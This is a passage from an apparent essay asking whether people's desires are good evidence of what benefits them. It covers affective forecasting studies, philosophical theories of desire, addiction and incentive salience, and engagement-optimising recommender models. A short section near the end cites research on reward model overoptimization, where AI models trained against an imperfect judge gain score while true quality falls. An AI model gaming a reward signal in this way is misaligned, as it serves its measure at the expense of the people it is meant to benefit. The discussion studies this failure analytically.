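A medical study described by the Happier Lives Institute found a similar pattern where much more was at stake. Among patients whose bowel surgery had left them with an external opening, those whose operation was reversible were less satisfied with their lives than those whose operation was permanent. The patients were not randomly assigned to the two operations, so differences in their illnesses could also explain this.

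### Dormitories and California

When people compare options, they tend to notice what differs between them. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) studied this in university students who were about to be randomly assigned to dormitories for the next three years. According to the Happier Lives Institute, the students predicted that physical features, which varied a lot between dormitories, would affect their happiness more than social features, which varied less. Yet when asked directly, the students said that social features were more important.

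The students did not choose their dormitories, so the study shows which features would probably have guided a choice, not that anyone chose badly. Wilson and Gilbert found that students in desirable and undesirable dormitories ended up almost equally happy, so a student who got the dormitory she wanted would have lost little by wanting it for the wrong reason. She would have lost more if she had given up something valuable to get it, such as living with her friends.

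The institute also cites a study relevant to a choice people do make, whether to move somewhere sunnier. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that people in California and the Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, at roughly 2.8 on a scale from −5 to 5. People in both regions thought Californians would be about 0.6 points more satisfied. Californians liked their weather better, but it mattered less to their overall satisfaction than people assumed. A Midwesterner who moved for the sunshine could therefore give up a good job or nearby family for little gain in satisfaction, though the study compared residents and did not follow anyone who moved.

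### Forecasts after marriage, bereavement and unemployment

For larger events, the best evidence comes from panel surveys, which question the same people year after year. Odermatt and Stutzer (2019), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, used a German panel whose members rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and predicted what it would be in five years. Neither question mentioned a particular event, which avoids the possible misreading that Levine and colleagues found in earlier forecasting studies.

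In the 2015 version of the study, Odermatt and Stutzer analysed answers from 1991 to 2004. They used each person's satisfaction and forecasts from at least three years before an event as a baseline, so that lifelong pessimism would not look like an error about the event. They then compared how much the event had shifted the person's forecast at the first interview afterwards with how much it had shifted their actual satisfaction five years on.

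Widowed people were at first 1.23 points less satisfied than their baseline, and they predicted that their satisfaction in five years would be 0.63 points lower than it turned out to be. People who had become unemployed or disabled were also too pessimistic, while newly married people were too optimistic. Workers who had lost their jobs because a plant closed underestimated their recovery even more than other unemployed people, so the error does not seem to be explained by pessimists being more likely to lose their jobs.

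Some of the widowed may have found new partners, which they could hardly have predicted, so Odermatt and Stutzer repeated the analysis with people whose status stayed the same for five years. The errors stayed similar for widowhood, disability and marriage, but not for unemployment. This suggests that people partly failed to foresee how they would get used to their new situation. People who married or lost a job more than once made somewhat smaller errors the next time, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

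These forecasts cannot have caused the events, because people made them afterwards. Newly married people had already decided to marry, and nobody chooses to be widowed. But failing to foresee adaptation could distort a choice, as a simplified version of Odermatt and Stutzer's model shows. A person's forecast of how satisfying something will be later mixes its true later value with its value at first:

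$$\text{forecast} = (1 - \alpha)\,U_{\text{later}} + \alpha\,U_{\text{first}}.$$

The person foresees adaptation perfectly when $\alpha = 0$ and ignores it when $\alpha = 1$. Suppose the car would give the man 3 points at first and 1 point after a year, while the trips would give him 2.5 and then 2. With $\alpha = 0.8$, he expects 2.6 points from the car after a year and 2.4 from the trips, so he buys the car, although the trips would actually give him twice as much after a year. With $\alpha = 0.5$, he expects 2 and 2.25, so he chooses the trips. In both cases he overestimates both options, but he overestimates the car more because he will get used to it faster.

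According to Medical Xpress (2019), Odermatt and Stutzer think the risk is greatest in trade-offs of this sort, because people adapt easily to material goods and less easily to social circumstances. *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2020) examined one such purchase. People who moved into a home they had bought were more satisfied with their lives. Like the kidney patients, they had correctly predicted an improvement, but they systematically overestimated the long-term gain. Whether any of them should have kept renting depends on what else they could have done with the money.

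Gilbert and Ebert decided which students could exchange a poster, so they can be fairly confident about what caused the difference in liking, but choosing the wrong poster hardly matters. The German panel covers events that change lives, but researchers cannot assign people to marry or lose a job. Comparing people with their earlier selves rules out stable differences between people as an explanation, but not other changes around the time of the event. None of these researchers followed people who made a major choice based on a forecast and then compared the result with the option they turned down. It is therefore plausible that forecasting errors lead people to choose slightly worse options or pay too much for good ones, but there is little evidence that they often lead people to much worse options.

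### Which forecasts people rely on

Forecasting errors also do less harm if people rely mainly on their more accurate forecasts. Carlson, Levine and Lench (2023), in *Using emotion to guide decisions*, asked 178 final-year medical students how they had ranked hospital training programmes. On a nine-point scale, the students rated how much they had relied on predictions of how intensely happy a programme would make them, how often they would feel happy and how long the happiness would last. They reported relying on intensity about a point more than on frequency or duration. The researchers found the same preference among students recalling how they had chosen colleges to apply to, voters in the 2020 US presidential election and, less strongly, students deciding whether to travel during the pandemic.

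Two of these groups also predicted how they would feel on an evening shortly after learning the result, then reported how they felt that evening. The table gives the average size of their errors, ignoring whether the predictions were too high or too low.

| Group | Intensity | Frequency | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students, training place | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| Voters, Biden's victory | 0.96 | 1.43 | 1.61 |

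People in both groups predicted intensity more accurately than frequency or duration. Duration looks worst partly because people rated it on a longer scale, but they rated intensity and frequency on the same scale, so scale length doesn't explain the difference between those two. Medical students who had predicted the intensity of their happiness more accurately were more satisfied with their programmes three months after starting. This is weak evidence that good forecasts lead to good choices, because students who had predicted the frequency of their happiness less accurately were also more satisfied. Carlson and colleagues suggest that optimists may both overestimate how often they will be happy and be more easily satisfied.

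People can also forecast accurately and still choose badly, if they consider how intense a feeling will be but not how often they will have it. Carlson and colleagues cite evidence that life satisfaction depends more on how often people feel happy than on how intensely. A young doctor may correctly predict that a place at a famous hospital will thrill her whenever she thinks about it, and choose it over a hospital where she would have enjoyed most working days. People gave most of these ratings after deciding, so they may also be wrong about what they relied on.

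### Choosing something other than happiness

Some choices that fail to make people happier don't come from bad forecasts. In the poster experiment, 22 of the 60 students took the poster they had ranked fourth instead of the one they had ranked third. Some may have had no real preference, but Gilbert and Ebert suggest that others had reasons unrelated to how much they liked the poster, such as planning to give it to a roommate.

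Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2012) studied such departures in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* They asked survey respondents which of two imaginary options they would choose and which would make them happier. One pair was a well-paid job that left less time for sleep and a worse-paid job that left more. The two answers usually matched. The exceptions were partly systematic, because people's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness helped to explain what they chose.

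These choices were hypothetical, and people may describe themselves as more high-minded or ambitious than they are. But someone who takes the better-paid job while expecting to be tired and less happy has not mispredicted how she will feel, and a more accurate forecast would not change her mind. Whether she has made a mistake depends on whether her welfare consists only of happiness.

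## What the findings do to the argument from desire to value

Mill compared desire with eyesight, and later philosophers have explained in more detail why desire might deserve similar trust. Some think that wanting something is a way of perceiving it as good. Others think that desires grow stronger when we enjoy what we wanted and weaker when it disappoints us. Both explanations depend on what causes desires, which is the subject of the experiments on wanting, liking and forecasting.

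### Desire as a kind of perception

Dennis Stampe argued in *The Authority of Desire* (1987) that wanting something is like perceiving it, because the thing seems good to the person who wants it. On his view, someone who sees a red apple has a reason to believe it is red before doing any reasoning, and someone who wants a swim likewise has a reason to think a swim would be good. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their *Introduction* to the collection *The Nature of Desire*, describe Graham Oddie's version of this view, on which a woman's longing for Kyoto just is Kyoto appearing good to her. Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, makes the related claim that feelings in general can reveal value before a person makes any judgement.

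One argument for the view comes from Warren Quinn, who imagined a man with an urge to turn on every radio he comes across. The man doesn't want music or news, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. Quinn thought such an urge gives the man no reason to act. Desires normally do make it reasonable to act, so a desire must involve more than an urge, and the obvious addition is that the person sees its object as good in some way.

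Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker reject this argument. They think the radio man would be just as puzzling if turning on radios did seem good to him. People can also want to tell a joke while knowing it is a bad idea, they argue, or want to watch a film before they have any opinion of it. Lauria and Deonna suggest in reply that a desire can be strange and still justify an action. If turning on radios seemed good to a woman, she might be irrational to leave them off, even if her taste is odd.

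Alex Gregory, in *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*, thinks Quinn's argument supports treating desires as beliefs instead of appearances. One reason he gives elsewhere is that people have rational control over their desires but not over how things appear to them. That seems right for many desires, but cravings behave more like appearances. A cigarette can still seem attractive to a smoker who is sure it will only harm her, just as two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal.

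Even if desires are appearances of value, they may not be reliable ones. Sight is reliable because light from a red apple causes the experience of seeing red, and a green apple would have caused a different experience. Stampe's comparison of desire with sight supports trusting desire only if a similar causal link connects what is good for people with what they want.

### Desires that learn from results

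Peter Railton proposes in *That Obscure Object, Desire* (2012) that a desire combines a positive feeling towards something with a striving to get it, and includes an expectation that the thing will be satisfying. *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009) describes someone who wants to try an exotic fruit because she expects a new and pleasant taste. If the fruit is bland, she will want it less next time. Railton thinks this makes desire good at finding things that mattered in our evolution, much as perception is good at finding truths that mattered.

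A very simple mechanism could do this, as Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, explain. A koala eats the leaves of only a few species, so it could be born with the right tastes, but rats and humans have to learn what to eat. An animal could keep a running average of how good each food has been and want the food in proportion to it. If the average after $n$ samples is $m_n$ and the next sample has value $v_{n+1}$, the new average is

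$$m_{n+1} = m_n + \frac{v_{n+1} - m_n}{n+1}.$$

Suppose three strawberries have averaged 6 and the fourth is a 10. The average rises to $6 + 4/4 = 7$, so one exceptional strawberry strengthens the desire a little. The animal comes to want strawberries roughly in proportion to how good past ones were, without needing any beliefs about them. A desire formed like this would be good evidence of their value, because better strawberries would have produced a stronger desire.

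*Structures of Dynamic Desire* raises the objection that the woman in the fruit example really wants a pleasant taste, and wants the fruit only as a means to it. If so, Railton's account may not cover things people want for their own sake. Holton and Berridge's model partly answers this, because the animal comes to want the strawberry itself. But it is harder to see how the model would apply to a desire for justice, because people don't sample justice as they do strawberries.

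*Desire's Own Reasons* argues, from how people regulate and update their desires, that a desire is correct if its object would bring subjective satisfaction, which is different from merely getting the object. On this view, a reliable desire is evidence of what will satisfy a person, but we need a further argument to show that being satisfied is good for them.

Addictive drugs interfere with this learning. Holton and Berridge think dopamine carries the signal that updates the desire, and that drugs boost this signal directly. Suppose a dose is worth 4, but the drug adds 5 to the difference $v_{n+1} - m_n$ each time. The desire will settle at 9, and further doses will not bring it down, because every dose adds the same error. Railton also thinks drugs act on wanting in a way that liking does not correct. Railton (2017), in *Desire and Addiction*, describes addiction as a failure of regulation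 within desire, and rejects the view that it is a desire so strong that it overpowers reason.

### The argument against relying on desire

If desire deserves trust because of how it responds to value, it should lose that trust where the response fails. The case against relying on it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A desire is evidence that something is good for a person only to the extent that whatever causes the desire varies with how good the thing is.
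2. The pull of a cue and a person's forecast can both change while the way the outcome would feel stays the same.
3. How a person's life feels is at least part of how well it goes.
4. So when a desire comes mainly from such a pull or forecast, it is weak evidence that its object is good.

A desire can be evidence that a thing is good for you even if the thing's value did not cause the desire. It is enough for the same condition to cause both, as in the salt experiment, where sodium deficiency made the rats want salt and also made salt good for them.

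Learning that a cue caused a desire is an undercutting defeater, like learning about the red lamp. It weakens the desire as evidence that the thing is good, but it does not show that the thing is bad. If a man wants a loaf because a bakery sprays an artificial scent into the street, the bread may still be excellent.

A desire based on a mistaken forecast can be better evidence of value than a desire triggered by a cue, because the forecast can be corrected. If a woman expects to rate a concert 8 and knows that she usually overestimates concerts by a point, she can expect a 7, and her desire is still some evidence that the concert would be good for her. When the scent of bread triggers a man's desire for it, the scent gives him no estimate to correct.

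### Whether incentive salience is desire

If incentive salience is not a kind of desire, experiments on it might show nothing about whether desires are reliable. Berridge usually puts "wanting" in quotation marks when he means incentive salience, to distinguish it from wanting in the ordinary sense. His chapter with the philosopher Richard Holton omits the quotation marks because Holton thought they were unnecessary. But both warn that a person may want something in this sense without judging it worthwhile.

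They think there are several kinds of desire. Someone who wants to visit St Petersburg will probably stop wanting to if she comes to think Moscow would be better. Cravings respond much less to beliefs. They also tend to lead straight to action unless the person stops them, whereas people weigh most other desires against one another first. Relapse is part of the evidence that cravings can persist despite what a person believes. People who have come through withdrawal know very well how much harm addiction does, yet they are much more likely to take up drugs than people who never started.

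Stampe gave an example of a state that can move a person towards an outcome without being a desire for it. A tennis player who believes he is about to double-fault may do so because of that belief, although he does not want to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses theories that avoid counting such a belief as a desire by defining desires as states whose function is to produce action. The player's belief does not have the function of causing a double fault. Incentive salience probably meets this definition, since its function seems to be to draw animals towards rewards.

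On the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire, amphetamine could make a rat work harder for sugar without increasing its desire for sugar. Schroeder distinguished motivation, pleasure and reward as three aspects of desire, and rejected the two widely accepted theories, according to Metapsychology's review of his book, *Three Faces of Desire*. He took reward to be fundamental. Roughly, he thought that to want something is for the brain to treat it as a reward and learn from it, which normally leads to motivation and pleasure.

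Defining "desire" more narrowly would keep it a reliable sign of value, but would also make desires harder to recognise. A woman who feels drawn to her phone can't tell by introspection how her brain classifies rewards, and someone who only sees what she chooses knows even less. However desire is defined, the experiments give us less reason to infer that something is good because a person feels drawn to it or repeatedly chooses it.

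Holton and Berridge extend their account to compulsive gambling, shopping and internet use. Unlike drugs, these activities do not boost dopamine directly, so the desire must have begun with something the person enjoyed or the brain registered as beneficial. But the desire fades very slowly if the enjoyment stops. If the woman's desire to scroll developed this way, it may be good evidence that she enjoyed her phone two years ago but poor evidence that she would enjoy it tonight.

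Another objection is that liking might be a kind of wanting. According to *Pleasure and Desire*, most philosophers who analyse pleasure define it through desire, so that a pleasant experience is one a person wants to have or continue. The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects there that people desire things they don't yet have, while much pleasure consists in enjoying things they do have. Even if the definition is right, wanting to pick up the phone differs from wanting the experience to continue once it has begun. The woman can strongly want to start scrolling and soon have little desire to go on.

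### Whether wanting something can make it good

According to desire theories of welfare, a person's life goes better when they get what they want. If this is right, wanting a thing helps make it good for them, as well as being evidence that it would be good. A cue that makes someone want chocolate would then also make chocolate better for them.

Chris Heathwood defends a desire theory that counts only desires in which something genuinely attracts a person, and excludes mere dispositions to pursue it. The radio man therefore gains nothing by turning on another radio. The cocaine users who chose doses they believed were placebo probably gained nothing from getting them, since they did not notice being drawn to one injection over the other. Conscious cravings are harder to classify. A smoker who longs for a cigarette is attracted to it in an obvious sense, so on this theory smoking it might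 do her some good.

Scrolling could still be bad overall for the woman with the phone. Heathwood argues that desire theories can allow for this, because fulfilling one desire can frustrate others. Suppose that fulfilling her desire to scroll is worth 3 to her, but scrolling makes her miss an hour's sleep and a chapter of her novel, which she also wants and which are worth 2 each. She would then lose 4 to gain 3. Even if every desire makes its object good to some extent, a single desire does not show what would be best for her.

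Mistaken forecasts also matter on most desire theories, since these count only what people want for its own sake. A professor may want tenure largely because she expects to enjoy it. If she gets it and doesn't enjoy it, she has the means but not the enjoyment she wanted it for.

The table compares how a cue and an exaggerated forecast affect a desire's value as a guide under different views of welfare.

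| What welfare consists in | Cue makes the desire stronger | Forecast of enjoyment is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | The added strength says little about how good the thing is | The thing is probably pleasant, but less than expected |
| Getting whatever one wants | Getting the thing is better for the person, unless it frustrates other desires | Getting the thing still counts, even if it disappoints |
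| Getting what genuinely attracts one for its own sake | Depends on whether the craving counts as attraction | The thing does not count if the person wanted it only for the enjoyment |
| Several goods, such as friendship and knowledge | The added strength says little, unless the cue goes with one of these goods | The thing may disappoint but still provide another good |

So desire theories only partly avoid the argument. They avoid it best when a person consciously wants the thing for itself and getting it does not frustrate something she wants more.

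### Goods other than pleasure

The argument doesn't assume that pleasure is all that matters, but this limits what it can prove. Suppose a man wants to find out whether his father was an informer for the secret police. He expects the answer to make him miserable but still wants it. Studies of enjoyment can't show that he is wrong to want it, because he wants the truth. The same goes for a couple who want children although they expect to be tired and worried for years, or a climber who wants to finish a hard route more than she wants a pleasant day.

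The premises therefore show only that some desires are weak evidence about how life will feel. To conclude that these desires are also weak evidence about what is good for us, we would have to show that their causes don't track truth, love or achievement either. That is easy to believe of a notification sound, if the phone makes the same sound for a message from a daughter in hospital and for an advertisement, but nothing similar seems to explain why the man wants to know about his father.

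People can also mistake a craving for interest in one of these goods. Someone who refreshes a news page every few minutes may say he wants to stay informed. If he keeps refreshing it when nothing new has happened, wanting to know the truth explains little of his behaviour.

### How far the doubt extends

Berridge observes that wanting and liking usually occur together in human life, so the argument gives no reason to distrust desires in general. It casts serious doubt only on desires with a suspect cause. In the earlier example with invented numbers, wanting something raised the probability that it was good from 50% to 67%. Suppose that one option in ten comes with a cue that makes people want 90% of the options it accompanies, whether good or bad. The 67% then falls only to 64%, but if a person knows that the cue is present, it falls to 50%.

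Desires can have suspect causes outside addiction too. In *The addict in us all*, Dill and Holton argue that incentive salience can also conflict with self-control in people without addictions, whether they are deliberating, forming an intention or carrying it out. The woman might decide at dinner to read, still intend to read at nine, and pick up her phone at ten past.

A harder objection is that the alternatives to a discounted desire can also be wrong. The woman could consult her memory of last night, a forecast of tonight or a friend's opinion, but memory gives too much weight to the best moment and the last one, the forecast may be mistaken, and the friend may disapprove of phones. If she rejects her desire because it is fallible, she seems to have the same reason to reject the alternatives too.

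But fallible evidence can correct other fallible evidence if the errors have different causes. Suppose that half of all options are good, and that the woman's desire and her friend's opinion are each twice as likely to favour a good option as a bad one. If their errors are independent and both favour an option, the odds that it is good are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the same advertisement influenced both of them, their agreement adds much less. The woman can therefore still treat her desires as evidence, but she has reason to check them against evidence that the phone did not influence.

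### What the gaps allow other people to do

If a person's desires can be poor evidence of what is good for her, others might claim the right to choose for her. Camerer (2006), in *Wanting, Liking, and Learning*, considers when choosing for someone could be justified, beginning with young children who die after swallowing poison. An economist who explains behaviour only through beliefs and preferences has to say that such a child either thought the poison was safe or preferred to die. Camerer thinks it would be better to ask whether the child had yet learned to want what it likes.

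He concludes that governments may be justified in intervening if there is a verifiable gap between wanting and liking, markets do not close it, and the intervention causes no other harm. He suggests that a government could, for example, require people to pass a short test on interest and debt before they get a credit card, or make the later drawbacks of a choice more vivid. It could also have people rate options blind before choosing between them, let an expert advise them or decide for them, or make them try things they would otherwise avoid.

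Camerer did not recommend these policies. He called the neuroscientific basis for them "flimsy" at the time, and worried that mild interventions would lead to intrusive ones or that interest groups would shape policies for profit. Making consequences vivid does not always work. He cites evidence that young offenders who went through programmes meant to scare them away from crime had rearrest rates at least as high as those who did not.

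The reasoning from brain science to policy also has a gap. The writer Will Wilkinson, quoted in Econlib (2006), argued that neuroscience can at most show that people's idea of their own interest shifts from one situation to another. Deciding which idea is right takes a value judgement. A television may be good for someone even if a cue made her want it, so banning the purchase would require further evidence.

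Cooling-off laws, which let buyers cancel certain purchases within a few days, don't require anyone else to decide whether a purchase is good for the buyer. Someone who has bought a television can reconsider away from the salesman, and if she still wants it then, her desire is better evidence that it is good for her than it was in the shop.

Helping people is easier to justify when they want to be free of a desire. Camerer gives the example of compulsive hand-washers who take medication to reduce the urge. Their wish to stop is also a desire and could be mistaken, but it doesn't come from the compulsion. Companies can profit from such wishes as well as from the urges. Television shopping channels make it easy to enjoy buying things, while resale sites let compulsive shoppers get rid of what they never use. Camerer thinks that whether markets will bring wanting and liking together depends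 on the details, including how aware people are of the gap between the two in themselves.

### When to trust a desire more or less

The economist Vilfredo Pareto helped establish the practice of inferring tastes from choices but, as Camerer points out, he defended it only for repeated choices. A man buying a food for the first time may buy too much, but he gradually corrects the mistake on later visits. This agrees with the running-average model, in which a desire becomes more accurate with each sample. Many important choices give people no chance to learn this way. Most people expect to plan only one wedding, for example, so they have to rely on advice, imitation and advertising.

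Cues can affect a choice before people begin to compare their options. In *Biased Choice and Incentive Salience*, Le Pelley, Watson and Wiers review evidence that earlier learning about rewards rapidly and automatically influences what people pay attention to. The desire that a cue adds can be very specific. Holton and Berridge describe an experiment in which people who had just eaten a full lunch ate more pizza after tasting a little pizza, and more ice cream after tasting a little ice cream. They were equally well fed in both cases, so the difference came from the taste.

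Changes in the body can make a desire a more or less reliable sign of what is good for a person. Thirst makes people want water when they need it. But when Camerer's wife was pregnant, she had a strong craving for lamb, one of her favourite foods, and almost vomited after one bite.

Delay causes a different problem, because people tend to give too much weight to the present. Learning to windsurf is uncomfortable at first and enjoyable later, so people may want it too little. Buying something on a credit card is pleasant at once, but the bill comes later, so they may want it too much.

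| Condition | Effect on how reliable the desire is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A cue is present | Usually lowers it | The cue can strengthen the desire without making the thing better |
| The body is in an altered state | Raises it if the state also changes what the person needs or will enjoy, and lowers it otherwise | Thirst makes water more useful, but a drug can increase wanting alone, and today's hunger is a poor guide to next week's meals |
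| The outcome is unfamiliar | Lowers it | The person has to imagine the outcome and has no results to learn from |
| The outcome is far off or long-lasting | Lowers it | People overlook how they will adapt and give too much weight to the present |
| The person has tried the thing often | Usually raises it | Disappointment can weaken the desire, unless a drug distorts the learning or the craving outlasts the enjoyment |

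The woman's desire for her phone meets two of these conditions. She has tried scrolling many times, which should make her desire more reliable, but the phone is beside her and lights up every few minutes, which should make it less reliable. If she left the phone in another room and still wanted to scroll after an hour without seeing or hearing it, she would have more reason to trust the desire, though it could still come from remembering last night as better than it was.

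## Mathematical models of systems that learn from behaviour

A recommender system, the software that decides what a video feed shows next, has a record of what the woman and other people did, but not her reasons for picking up her phone. Engineers describe each clip by features such as topic and length, and train the system to predict from past behaviour whether a given person will click on it and how long she will watch. The system puts the clips with the highest predictions at the top of the feed. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) points out that this approach treats behaviour as a stand-in for what people want, need or value, although much of the behaviour on busy platforms is fast, emotional reaction.

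Companies also run A/B tests, showing two versions of a feed to different groups of users and keeping the version that gets more engagement (clicks, watch time and other recorded use). If clips that end on a cliffhanger keep people watching, both methods will favour cliffhangers, even if nobody intends this, and whether people enjoy the clips or just find it hard to stop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform ran a campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign produced, and the platform became more engaging by accident.

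### Selecting for want also selects for pull

A simple model shows how a system that looks only for engagement ends up finding the gap between wanting and welfare. Let the want that people show for a clip be the sum of the clip's value to them and a pull that adds nothing to its value. Measure both from the average clip, so that 0 is average, and assume that they are independent and follow bell-shaped normal distributions. The expected value of a clip for which people show a want of $w$ is then

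$$E[\text{value} \mid \text{want} = w] = w \times \frac{\text{var}(\text{value})}{\text{var}(\text{value}) + \text{var}(\text{pull})},$$

where var stands for variance, a measure of how much something differs from clip to clip. The fraction is the share of the variation in want that comes from value. If value and pull vary equally, a clip with a want of 4 has an expected value of 2 and an expected pull of 2. If pull varies four times as much as value, the same clip has an expected value of only 0.8 and an expected pull of 3.2.

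*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same formula for AI models trained to get high scores from an imperfect judge of quality. Part of the gain in score comes from real quality and part from the judge's errors, in proportion to how much each varies.

When a system picks the most wanted clip from a large catalogue, that clip can have a lot of pull. If value has a variance of 1, the most valuable of 1,000 clips has an average value of about 3.2. The most wanted clip has an average value of only 2.3 if pull also has a variance of 1. If pull has a variance of 4, the most wanted clip has an average value of 1.4 and an average pull of 5.8.

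Even then, the clip is better than one picked at random, which would have an average value of 0. In this model, selecting for want gives people less value than their behaviour suggests, but it doesn't make them worse off. This result depends on both assumptions.

Value and pull may not be independent. If the clips with the most pull tend to be the worst ones, their covariance $c$ is negative, and the fraction becomes

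$$\frac{\text{var}(\text{value}) + c}{\text{var}(\text{value}) + \text{var}(\text{pull}) + 2c}.$$

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives this fraction for extreme selection when value varies more than pull. The fraction is then always positive, so more selection still brings more value. If pull varies more, the fraction can be negative. For example, if value has a variance of 1, pull has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25. A clip with a want of 4 then has an expected value of −1, so the system would do worse than chance.

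Pull may also not follow a bell curve. Some quantities, such as wealth, have "heavy tails", meaning that very large amounts are far more common than a bell curve implies. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if pull has much heavier tails than value and the two are independent, extreme selection for want brings no gain in value. A clip with an extraordinary want almost certainly has it because of an extreme pull, which is unrelated to its value. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors go with low value, so extreme selection reduces value to its minimum.

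It is unclear which case applies to real systems. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that feedback loops between a recommender and its users might produce heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score chatbots' answers and found mostly light tails. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports experiments in which true quality rose and then fell as training pushed the score up, a pattern that independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused.

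### A session with two decision makers

The selection formula covers one clip at a time and leaves out the woman's decisions to open and close the app. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model the whole session. They assume the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so greed causes none of the problems in their model. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

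They treat the user as two decision makers. A reflective self ("system 2") thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. An impulsive self ("system 1") reacts only to the item on the screen. Four numbers describe the content:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she still wants more.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else she could do in the time an item takes.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
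- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, who then goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

As long as the reflective self wants more, both selves are content to continue. She watches one item for certain, a second with probability $q$, a third with probability $q^2$, and so on, for an average of $1 + q + q^2 + \dots = 1/(1-q)$ items. Each item is worth $v - W$ to her, where $W$ is the value of what she gives up to watch it.

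Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when the impulsive self lets go. She watches one unwanted item with probability $p$, a second with probability $p^2$, and so on, or $p/(1-p)$ on average. These items give her nothing and each costs her $W$. Her expected welfare $S$ and the expected length of the session $T$ are therefore

$$E[S] = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

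If the first expression is negative, she does not open the app, and both welfare and session length are zero.

Take $W = 1$ and $v = 2$, and let the platform try out different kinds of content:

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
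| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The last two rows have the same average session length, so a platform that measures this cannot tell them apart. In one, she gets twice as much out of the app as she did at the start, but in the other she is no better off than if she had never opened it. If the platform tests each change against the starting point, it will count either one as a success and adopt it.

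In the model, users can also quit suddenly. As the platform makes its content more moreish, sessions lengthen from 10 items to 20. If $p$ then rises even slightly above 10/11, the user's reflective self expects to lose by opening the app and stops opening it, so her use falls from 20 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, often the heaviest users. In a real population, use would fall more gradually because people with better things to do would leave earlier. A platform that also counted its visitors might therefore get some warning.

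More moreishness can be good for the user, because the content that grips the impulsive self may also be better. Suppose that each item's value is $2 + p$, with $q$ still at 0.9. As $p$ rises from 0 to about 0.68, sessions lengthen from 10 items to 12 and welfare rises from 10 to 14.7. As $p$ rises further, sessions lengthen to more than 29 items while welfare falls to zero. Session lengths alone therefore don't show when welfare starts to fall.

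### When longer sessions are better sessions

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, there are only two possible explanations: either it is more moreish than the best content, or it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. For example, with $v = 1.2$, $q = 0.96$ and no moreishness, a session lasts 25 items but is worth only 5. The user hasn't lost control, but she would be better off with the original content, which was worth 10 over ten items.

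Engagement is therefore a good guide when no content is very moreish and all content has about the same value per item. Suppose that $p$ is never above 0.1, that every kind of content has a value within 0.05 of 2, and that the best content would hold her for 20 items and be worth about 20. Kleinberg and colleagues' formula then implies that a platform that maximizes engagement gives her at most about 2.2 less value than the best content would. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

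A platform can test for moreishness by changing its design. A reminder to take a break gives the reflective self a chance to leave, so it should shorten the 20-item sessions in which the user wants only half the items and have little effect on those in which she wants them all. Autoplay should lengthen the half-unwanted sessions, because it makes it easier for the impulsive self to continue. But these tests work only if the designer is right about how breaks and autoplay affect people, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot establish that.

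### Why behaviour alone cannot identify welfare

More detailed records of behaviour would not solve the problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) separate a person's values from her "planner", the process that turns those values into actions, including mistakes. They prove that any set of values fits any behaviour if we assume a suitable planner. The woman who scrolls every night may value scrolling and choose well, or value her novel and choose badly. Her behaviour is even consistent with wanting above all never to touch a phone and reliably doing the opposite of what she wants.

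Watching a person in more situations does not settle what she values, because rival explanations of her behaviour can each be extended to fit whatever she does next. Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle it either, since one of the simplest is that she is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does. Reversing both the values and the planner (the process that turns values into actions) in a sensible account of her also produces an account that is about as simple and predicts the same behaviour. To choose between these accounts, we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as the assumption that people who regret an evening are usually right to.

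This proof allows for every kind of mistake, including the possibility that the woman does the opposite of what she wants, which nobody seriously believes. The difficulty remains when economists consider only a few plausible kinds of mistake, as they usually do. According to *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026), several standard models of imperfect choice have more than one version that fits the data, even when economists know what a person would choose from every possible menu. Those versions can have different implications for what is good for the person.

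Zhu (2026) shows in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* that neural data, such as brain scans, can distinguish between two theories of a decision that predict the same choices, if the theories imply different brain signals. But no measurement can show which of a person's choices count towards her welfare.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) gives each item one value for how much it enriches a person and another for how much it tempts her. A platform can observe neither value, so the paper proposes estimating both from people's behaviour, their explicit feedback, and assumptions about what they would otherwise be doing.

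### Users who try to teach the system

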